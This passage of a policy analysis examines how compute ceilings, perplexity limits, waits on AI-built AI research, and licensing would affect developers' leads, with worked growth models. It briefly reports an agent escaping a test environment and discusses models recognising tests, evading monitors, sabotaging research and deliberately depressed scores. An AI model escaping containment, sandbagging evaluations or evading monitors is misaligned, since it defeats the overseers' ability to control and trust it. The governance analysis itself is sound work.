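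Developers bunch together under a compute ceiling because none of them can get a better model by using more computing power than the limit allows. Every company that can afford the largest legal training run has a reason to make one, and that run gets cheaper as chips improve. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, describes two effects of improvements in compute efficiency. Reaching a given capability costs less, so more developers can do it (the access effect), and the biggest spenders can train still better models (the performance effect). Those companies therefore keep discovering new capabilities first while older ones spread to other developers. A compute ceiling leaves the access effect alone but stops the biggest spenders from pulling ahead through larger runs, though they can still do so through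 better algorithms.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Each entry in the table is the factor by which better algorithms multiply the effective compute of a training run under a fixed legal ceiling.

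| Compute needed halves every | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 5.9 times |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 28 times | 147 times |

After two years at the middle rate, a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP would permit models as capable as those that needed 8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start. To keep the capability limit constant, the regulator would have to cut the ceiling to an eighth of its original level over that time.

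*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) traces most of the efficiency gains to the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run, and small models improved much more slowly, so a low ceiling might hold back progress more than the table implies. But efficiency may now be improving faster than it did in Ho's data. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research to such gains.

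A compute ceiling can favour the developer with the best unpublished methods. Suppose company A plans a run of 10^27 FLOP with ordinary methods. Company B can afford only 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but its secret methods are three times as efficient, so its run is equivalent to 6 × 10^26 FLOP with ordinary methods, and A leads. Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, A's run is limited to 10^26, while B's is equivalent to 3 × 10^26. B now leads, and A cannot regain the lead by buying more compute. If A's methods improve at the middle rate in the table, A needs about 13 months to match B's current efficiency.

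Such a ceiling also makes secrecy more valuable, so companies would probably publish less and guard their staff more closely. But B's position is less secure than the arithmetic suggests, because A still has five times as many chips and, if the ceiling applies to each run separately, can use them for thousands of small experiments in search of better methods. Those experiments would help only to a degree, since Gundlach's results show that some methods prove their value only in large runs. A company with many chips and good researchers, like the leading American ones, would do well on either account.

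The rule also has to specify which compute counts. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, pointed out that governments were basing laws on the size of *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. But companies were also getting gains from "reasoning", in which a model spends more compute on each question when it answers. A limit on pretraining alone would not restrict those gains. Caputo also cited growing evidence that gains from pretraining were stalling, but OpenAI's results from 2026 have made that part of the argument out of date.

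### Limits on measured capability

A ceiling on capability doesn't loosen as algorithms improve, because it sets the same limit no matter how efficiently a developer uses computing power. However, a model can be tested only after it has been trained, and by then its developer could use it in secret or someone could steal it.

Tests are also imprecise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a margin of error from 151.5 to 158.4. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that range equals about six months of progress, more than the gaps between the leading American companies. A regulator with a limit of 155 could not have been confident whether Gemini 3 Pro was legal.

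A ceiling would also give a company close to the legal limit a reason to want low test scores, whereas companies now tune their models to get high ones. A regulator would therefore need a test whose scores are hard to lower on purpose, and this requirement is the main subject of a recent exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic.

### OpenAI's proposal

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring AI progress by perplexity, one of the oldest measures in language modelling. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. If so, how well models predict should show how fast AI is advancing, whichever techniques a company adds afterwards.

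*Perplexity* measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. It is *e* raised to the average *loss*, where the loss on each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Suppose a model gave the next three tokens in a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely options each time. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

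OpenAI has tracked this measure since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, it has used a sample of its internal code kept out of the training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). The perplexities below follow from the published losses, assuming natural logarithms.

| OpenAI's models | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
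| GPT-4o and o1 | about 0.904 | 2.5 |
| Models that began to solve open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Next range in which Pachocki expects transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

These differences look small, but they add up over thousands of tokens. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 (0.156 a year) as it had from 2022 to early 2026 (0.022 a year). A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and between five and six months at the new one.

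Pachocki said he did not know which abilities would appear in the next range. He expected models to become harder to check for bad behaviour and to recognise more often when someone was testing them. He asked developers to agree, by the time they first use such models, on how to evaluate them and how to search for flaws in the arguments that they are safe. He also proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", in a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026). Further limits would follow the first, which developers would not pass until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of a milestone was a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

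A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to themselves. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggested that the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and that a developer should have to show adequate safeguards before it passes each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman said OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, and called on every frontier developer to make the same commitment.

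They wanted common rules partly so that cautious companies would not fall behind. Constantin reports OpenAI's statement that it had lost ground to competitors by pausing the training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment. But neither essay set the first limit. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the limit should be or when it should take effect, and that Altman and Brockman did not name anyone to check compliance or any penalty for violations.

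The milestone for raising the limit could affect a company's lead as much as the limit itself. If the limit rises for everyone once one company publishes a better monitor, all developers at the limit can resume together. If each company has to show that its own monitoring works, the one with the best safety research resumes first and has a reason to keep its methods secret. OpenAI's wording, "our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior", is consistent with either rule.

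### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. Kaplan considered loss a far better measure of capability than total training compute, but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for good answers and successful actions. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but Kaplan puts them at 127 and 142.5 points on a capability index. The Rupture Brief describes the index as Anthropic's own, while Kaplan's essay refers to Epoch's. If the index is Epoch's, the difference equals about 13 months of progress at the recent pace.

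OpenAI's history supports him. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all of the progress came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the best capability score began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024, during that period. A limit set in 2023 at GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of these advances. It would restrict developers much more now that pretraining is improving again.

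Kaplan also objected that a company can make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives zero probability to any token containing one, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. A developer could also do this more subtly, by cutting the probability the model gives to one token in every hundred to a thousandth of its proper value. The average loss would rise by 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07, so a model with a true loss of 0.69 would seem to have a loss of 0.76. That would hide more than five months of progress at this year's rate.

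Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training the model a little further to bring out what its developer had suppressed. But Larsen and colleagues warn that some cases would be unclear, such as a company that adopts a new way of splitting text into tokens or trains its model to predict several tokens at once. Kaplan accepted that companies can also game broad capability tests, but thought doing so would cost them more.

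Kaplan's remaining objection was that if a rule limits only pretraining, companies will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought might be the more dangerous path. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier*, agrees that more reinforcement learning tends to make models less aligned with what people want, but he thinks Kaplan takes his own alignment scores too literally. Kaplan called the scores only suggestive evidence.

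The two companies' losses are also not comparable, since each measures loss on its own code. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same 100-word passage equally well, with a total loss of 117. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens, its average loss is 0.90. If the other uses 170 tokens, its average loss is 0.69. The second company has to stop although its model is no better, so a careless choice of unit could decide which company leads.

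This is easy to fix by measuring loss per character on a shared, secret set of texts. Several OpenAI employees replied that such adjustments were not hard, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could put together a suitable dataset fairly easily. Until someone does, nobody outside the companies can tell which company would reach a limit first.

*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Ivanov, estimates how much a working limit on loss would slow developers down, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch's index from its release date and the loss of its pretrained base, adjusted for differences in tokens. For a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. That is 52 percent of the full pace, with a range of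 35 to 75 percent. If closed models behave the same way, the limit would cut the speed of progress by about half at most.

So a limit on loss would slow progress above a set level of capability rather than stop it. If a leader improves by 14 points a year, a follower six months behind trails by seven points. If the leader slows to 52 percent of its earlier speed when it reaches the limit, and the follower does the same six months later, the gap shrinks to about 3.6 points and stays there. The gap could grow again if the leader is also better at reinforcement learning. Ivanov warns that his result may not carry over to closed models, especially once companies have no other way to improve.

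Larsen and colleagues raise a more serious concern about a decisive lead, which is that today's pretrained models may already be good enough for later training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. That researcher could then probably build still more capable systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal as a baseline that companies could extend, but would prefer it to include limits on research into new pretraining methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, prefers to restrict the compute that companies use, because limits on finished models let AI research continue. Kaplan suggested embedded evaluators and independent testers, whereas OpenAI's essays included no outside check. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan also thought regulatory scrutiny might deter cheating.

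### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would write a capability ceiling into US law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September 2026, and Congress has not passed it. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would also outlaw systems with any of several listed "precursor" traits. A ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to enforce in time, because no one could be certain of a violation until the system had been built.

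The precursor list has drawn the sharpest criticism. The magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would prohibit systems that already exist. If that reading is right, the ceiling is below the present frontier. The leading companies would have to withdraw their best models, while a follower whose models lacked the listed traits could keep selling them. The gap between American developers would narrow almost at once, and developers outside American jurisdiction would be free to overtake them.

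A ban based on traits is also harder for a company to plan for than a numerical limit. A developer can keep a training run below 10^26 FLOP and forecast its loss fairly well, but it often cannot predict which abilities the new model will have. Unless inspectors tested every new model, a reckless company could gain the lead by building models that a cautious one would avoid for fear of breaking the law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would restrict what developers do with AI but not how capable their models can be.

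### What piles up under a ceiling

A common argument against any ceiling is that it creates an *overhang*. Companies keep buying chips and finding better algorithms while the ceiling is in force, then use them all at once when it ends. In that case, the ceiling would delay progress only briefly, and an unusually fast burst of progress would follow.

How bad this would be depends on how much actually accumulates. Assume that without a ceiling, the compute used in the largest training runs would quadruple every year and algorithms would become 2.8 times as efficient, the middle rate in the table above. Together, these gains would multiply the value of the largest run by about 11 each year. Suppose a government then freezes capability for one year.

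If chips and ideas accumulate at the full rate during the freeze, the first run after it is worth 11 times the last one before it. A year's progress arrives at once, and developers are back on the old trend as soon as they finish that run. If they accumulate at half the rate in logarithmic terms, the first run is worth 3.3 times as much. Six months' progress still arrives at once, but developers stay six months behind the old trend. If nothing accumulates, there is no jump, and developers stay a full year behind.

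Companies would probably keep accumulating chips under most ceilings, because they can earn money by running existing models on them, though investors might pay for fewer chips if better models were illegal. Ideas would be harder to accumulate, because researchers often learn what works by training large models, and each generation of models helps with the research for the next. But small experiments would continue, and models below the limit could still assist with research.

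OpenAI's loss curve may offer a hint of what a release of stored progress looks like. OpenAI's loss hardly moved between 2023 and 2025, although chips and methods improved and nobody banned better pretraining. Afterwards it fell seven times as fast. That would fit a release of stored progress, but it would also fit other explanations, such as AI that speeds up research. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small, though Mowshowitz doubts that this explains it.

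The developer that had stored the most would lead after a burst, even if another had reached the ceiling first. Suppose two developers are level when the year ends, but one has twice as many chips for its next run. At an elevenfold increase a year, a factor of two is worth about three and a half months. If that developer also has secret methods that are three times as efficient, it is about nine months ahead, which is more than the usual lag between American companies today. The earlier gap would have closed under the ceiling, but a larger one would have formed that outsiders could not see until the limit was lifted.

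The incentive to cheat grows as unused algorithms accumulate. In this example, a company that kept accumulating them at the full rate for a year and then broke the rule could jump a year ahead of every rival that obeyed it. Larsen and colleagues point to the same danger, and add that someone could steal the unused algorithms and benefit from them without having done the research. Stein-Perlman expects that if China stole them, the United States would probably abandon its slowdown.

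In defense of ceilings, Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a slowdown harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time did good. A year in which safety researchers can study models just below the limit may be worth a riskier year later. They also note that almost every way of slowing AI creates some kind of overhang. If a rule moves chips from research to other work, companies can move them back, and if it delays the release of finished models, those models accumulate.

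A regulator could also raise the ceiling in steps. If it let the value of the largest run double every three and a half months, developers would take a year to use up the elevenfold store of chips and methods in the example, and none could legally leap ahead in a single run. Followers would catch up with the leader at each step, provided they could afford the larger runs. But developers would still hold unused chips and methods during that year, so the gain from breaking the rule would shrink only gradually, and new discoveries would increase that gain.

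The ceiling might also never lift. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone will soon know how to show convincingly that it is safe to resume. If he is right, there would be no legal burst of progress, and the stored research would matter only to those who steal it or break the rules. Limiting research would keep the store smaller, but a regulator would then have to monitor companies' daily work as well as inspect their finished models.

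## Limits on using AI to build better AI

Several proposals would restrict how developers use AI in their own research, rather than restricting finished models. They target recursive self-improvement because it could make a lead of a few weeks far more valuable than it is today.

### How a short lead could grow

The process starts when a developer uses a finished model to help build the next one. The finished model writes code for experiments, runs them and suggests what to try next. The experiments lead to better algorithms and training data, so the next model is more capable and does the same work faster.

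*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei describing the use of AI to build better AI as a broad spectrum of activities. The spectrum runs from routine jobs that AI companies have given to models for years, such as writing code to filter data, to "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement), in which models build one successor after another without human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks AI cannot do the latter yet but may be able to soon.

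If progress is steady, capability doubles every 3.6 months, say, however capable the models already are. With *x* as the number of doublings since today and *v* as the present speed in doublings per month, this means

d*x*/d*t* = *v*.

With recursive self-improvement, speed rises with capability. A simple version is

d*x*/d*t* = *v* · 2^(*x*/4),

in which research speed doubles each time capability has doubled four times. The four is an assumption that makes the effect easy to see. The table gives the results for a leader that is six weeks ahead of an otherwise identical follower.

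| Doublings since today | Steady: months taken | Steady: leader's gap | Rising speed: months taken | Rising speed: leader's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.3 times | 0 | 1.3 times |
| 4 | 14 | 1.3 times | 10 | 1.7 times |
| 8 | 29 | 1.3 times | 16 | 2.6 times |
| 12 | 43 | 1.3 times | 18 | 5.6 times |
| 16 | 58 | 1.3 times | 19.5 | 19 times |

The follower stays six weeks behind throughout, because it passes through the same levels at the same speeds. But when speed rises, the leader makes the last four doublings in less than six weeks, so it finishes them before the follower starts them. This meets Bostrom's condition for a single project to end up alone in front. The formula also gives infinite capability after 21 months, which is impossible, so at some point it must stop describing AI research. Disagreements about recursive self-improvement are mostly about how soon that point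 comes.

### How much AI speeds up research now

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by May 2026 its model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase, and a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic conceded that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview let them produce four times as much as they would without AI, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. An outside estimate, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, put the speedup at only about 1.55 times.

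Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. The average speedup rose from 3x in May 2025 to 52x in April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and asked models for a better next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

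METR found a similar split in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

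The best evidence on the overall effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal test results, staffing, computing power and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR finds that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The speedup estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if models from other companies are included.

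Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The secrecy that protects a lead also makes it harder for the public to judge whether the lead is growing.

For overall progress to double, researchers would have to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster by working backwards from METR's figure. Some progress comes from bigger training runs, which AI researchers do not speed up, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If both matter equally and computing power stays the same, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to work four to nine times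 as fast. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra puts the present speedup nearer ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks that AI deserves less of the credit. A company whose researchers speed up has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments, and that also speeds up progress. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

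software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

Doubling the speed of progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if research compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. After accounting for this, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. That would make the feedback weaker than METR's figure suggests and research compute a better target for regulation.

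The acceleration is also in some doubt. METR relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, note that Epoch's public index showed no recent speedup as of August. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on the top end of Epoch's. Todd considers coding the better guide to whether a feedback loop has begun. But models could become much better at coding without becoming better at deciding what to research.

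### Whether scarce computing power would stop it

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI might take off, argued in *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* that software might improve ten times as fast once AI could do all AI research. He guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the previous five years and computing power the rest. He thought any of several bottlenecks might prevent the acceleration, including expensive experiments, the time needed to train each new model and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but he considered none of them decisive.

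By Greenblatt's formula, a tenfold speedup with a fixed supply of chips would take about 66 times as much research labour. A company could get that labour by running many copies of a capable model, but the copies need chips too, which leaves fewer for experiments.

The opposing argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up part of a job can only speed up the whole job so much, because the rest still takes as long as before. If AI did 80 percent of research work instantly and the other 20 percent took as long as before, research would go only five times as fast. Anthropic has already met such a limit, because people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

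The disagreement is about whether better researchers can make the same progress with fewer or smaller experiments. If they can, extra labour keeps speeding up research, as in Greenblatt's formula. But if some discoveries need large training runs regardless of the researcher's skill, the supply of chips limits how fast research can go. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a simple extrapolation puts full RSI less than a year away. However, a bottleneck that does not appear at twice the old speed could still appear at five or ten times that speed.

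Whether labour or chips matter more also determines which developer would benefit from using AI to build better AI. If labour matters most, the developer with the best model extends its lead. If chips matter most, a model lead of a few weeks gives little advantage, and a follower with more research compute can overtake. Under Greenblatt's formula, a developer with twice as much research compute makes software progress 1.4 times as fast.

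### Waiting periods

One of Amodei's five principles for US legislation is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Developers would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, adds that the framework would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

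Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment. For the first 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though its staff can still use it for safety and security work. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

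A 14-day delay slows research little while generations are months apart, because researchers keep using the previous model. If a new model makes research 20 percent faster than the previous one, the delay loses less than three days of progress per generation. A delay seriously limits progress only when generations are very short. If each model built its own successor, a 14-day delay would allow at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day delay would allow about four.

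The growth equation can show how this works. Let research speed depend on the capability the developer had *W* months ago, so that

d*x*/d*t* = *v* · 2^(*x*(*t* − *W*)/4).

The results below are for the same pair of developers as before, with both obeying the rule from today.

| Waiting period | Immediate slowdown | Months until the leader has made 16 doublings | Leader's gap at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
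| None | none | 19.5 | 19 times |
| 14 days | 2% | 21 | 14 times |
| 90 days | 13% | 25.5 | 6.5 times |
| 9 months | 30% | 34 | 4 times |

All three waits reduce the gap by weakening the feedback that makes it grow, but none of them closes it. The 14-day wait adds only about a month in total, so it matters mainly if Anthropic lengthens it or other developers copy it.

Häggström reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler calculation. If Anthropic were six generations away from losing control of its models, waiting 14 days each time would delay that loss by only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. He thinks Anthropic should wait much longer whatever its rivals do. In the equation, however, a leader six weeks ahead would fall behind after about ten months if it alone waited 90 days. If it alone waited 14 days, it would still be ahead after 16 doublings, but by only about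 a week.

An inspector could check compliance by comparing the date a model finished training with records of which model did which research job. Deciding what counts as capability research would be harder. A company could label such work as safety research, or release its improvements in steps so small that no new model counts as "significantly" more capable. It could also have the new model train a small one that the rule does not cover, then use the small model for research.

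### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues set out four ways for the US government to slow domestic AI development. The simplest is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including unreleased ones. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to run models for outside customers. Inspectors would have little trouble deciding what counts as a violation, because any training run to improve a frontier model would break the rule. A company could still train in secret on chips it had not declared.

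A pause that covers every developer leaves the gap between them unchanged, unlike a ceiling, because each has to stop where it is. A pause that covers only the most capable models works like a ceiling. Foreign developers can catch up under either kind of pause. Lifland and colleagues see a pause as a stopgap until the government can put better rules in place.

Their next option would let training continue but limit the computing power available for it. Companies would have to use perhaps 70 percent of their computing power for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. They would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research, so any discovery that made models more capable would help their rivals too. Auditors would therefore not have to judge whether a project really was safety research. The government would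 adjust the percentages according to how fast capabilities were rising.

By Greenblatt's formula, cutting a company's capabilities research from 60 percent of its computing power to 5 percent would slow its software progress to about a third of its former speed. A leader with five times as many chips as a follower would still have five times as much computing power for research, so the rule would do little to change their order. It would most hurt developers with many chips and few customers, such as a research start-up or a state project, because they could not easily fill the 70 percent. A company could get round the rule by selling computing power to a friendly firm that does AI research and shares the results.

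A third proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only after a set time had passed since it finished training, with nine months as the best guess. This would slow the feedback and also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to its own goals.

The leader would lose most under a rule that only let developers use models at least nine months old for AI research. Today it can do that research with a model nobody else has. Under the rule, a follower could usually use the same model as the leader, because the leader would have put it on sale long before, unless it refused to sell to rivals. The leader would keep its advantage in chips, staff and unpublished methods, but lose the head start it gets from exclusive use of the best model for AI research.

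The fourth option, which Lifland and colleagues consider the best in principle, limits risk directly. Independent assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the government might require each company to keep its existential risk below 1 percent a month. At 1 percent a month, one company would still create a risk of about 11 percent over a year, and five companies together would create about 45 percent if their risks were independent.

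A risk limit would let a company advance if it had a strong case that doing so was safe, so it could favour the developer with the best safety research over the one with the best model. It would also reward companies for agreeing to use less efficient but safer methods. But nobody can measure existential risk to within 1 percent. Companies would look for lenient assessors, and a government could use the same discretion to hold back a developer it disliked. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that a risk limit is more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government than the other options.

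### A bill in California

Two of these ideas reached the California legislature in December 2026. Senator Josh Becker's SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would cap the share of computing power that the largest developers spend on frontier research and make them wait before using a new model for that research. Both rules would start in April 2027, but the bill does not yet specify the percentage or the length of the wait. Amodei wants any federal law to let states go further, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees.

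Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who advised one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, support it in *Analyzing SB 27*. They think it might gain a year of extra time, though they call that estimate quite optimistic, and they found several loopholes. The most serious exempts models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Algorithms may already be improving so quickly that a new model below that threshold would be better at research than the larger, older models the rule allows. Like a compute ceiling, the exemption would then favour the developer with the most efficient methods.

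A company with a wide mix of chips could also assign them to make research look like a small share of its computing power, while a rival with only one kind of chip could not. Start-ups could use a new model for AI research during its developer's waiting period, and their results might reach that developer. Independent checks of companies' compute figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Until then, an honest company would lose ground to one that misreported its figures.

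### Whether to impose limits yet

Fist and Khan take the danger seriously but do not want to impose a general slowdown now. They consider it plausible that AI will take over most AI research, and they list greater concentration of power among the risks. Companies now keep their best models in-house for weeks or months. If progress sped up, the models they held back would be far more capable than those available to the public, and a single company might gain a large advantage in cyber operations, persuasion or business.

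If pacing becomes necessary, they would have the government identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them based on careful analysis. It would then encourage companies to move staff and chips from that work to safety research, defences against misuse and practical uses of AI. They argue that this need not slow innovation overall, since the same resources could speed up work in other fields. For now, they recommend preparation, including technology for verifying what companies do and more transparency about automated research.

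They also want to extend the US lead over other countries to give the government more time to manage the risks. One reader objected that this sounds like a reason to keep accelerating. The two aims are compatible if the lead comes from slowing rivals abroad, but they conflict if it depends on American companies automating their research faster.

Some critics see no need to regulate the use of AI to build better AI. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, who wrote that big AI companies were joining a "hype train", and the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who expects AI to keep progressing, perhaps faster, and sees no cause for concern. If they are right, a waiting period would do little harm because a new model adds little to research, but a strict cap on research compute would delay useful products for no benefit.

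Anthropic's main worry is instead that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely let the least careful developers catch up, though the company thinks a slowdown that worked would probably be good. This worry is a stronger objection to caps and long waits that don't cover some serious competitors than to the same rules applied to all of them. It also applies less to a short wait, which slows the leader only slightly until AI does most of the research.

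The best time to introduce a limit is also hard to judge. A rule that starts early slows research that poses little danger, while one that starts late may come after the feedback has made the lead large. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR published that view in November, nearly four months later. In the growth equation, the leader makes about eight of its 16 doublings in the last four months, so a regulator that learned of the danger with the same delay could miss half of the growth the limit was meant to slow.

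## Testing, licensing and the cost of compliance

Most AI laws in force today require developers to assess the risks of their models, publish the results and report accidents, but do not limit capability or research speed. Several proposals would add outside tests or government approval. Complying with these rules takes money and time. The paperwork costs a small company about as much as a large one, so it is a bigger burden for the small company. Delays do the most harm to the developer that would have released first.

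### How a test delays a model

A developer can assess a model while still training it, so a duty to assess and publish may not delay the release at all. Outside testers need a nearly finished model, which they then study for days or weeks. If they find a problem, the developer has to fix it and submit the model again. Under a licensing rule, the developer also has to wait for an official decision.

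Suppose a leader finishes a model three months before a follower finishes a similar one. The gap between their releases then depends on how long each waits for approval.

| Leader waits | Follower waits | Gap between releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 3 months |
| 1 month | not at all | 2 months |
| 3 months | 1 month | 1 month |
| 3 months | not at all | none |

A follower may not have to wait if its training run is too small for the rule to cover. Even if the rule covers it, it may wait less than the leader, because testers need time to work out how to test an ability they have never seen but can reuse those tests on the next model. Similarly, the EU's code of practice for large models waives outside evaluation for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process.

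If a testing rule covers only releases, the leader can use its new model internally while the agency tests it. Its researchers then have the model to themselves for longer, and followers wait longer to train on its outputs. The rule can therefore lengthen the leader's internal lead even as it shortens the lead the public sees.

A rule that also requires approval before internal use or further training slows research, because the delay recurs with every model. If generations are four months apart and each needs a month for approval, each generation takes five months, or 25 percent longer. A follower that needed no approval would make up a three-month lag in three generations.

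### What the law requires

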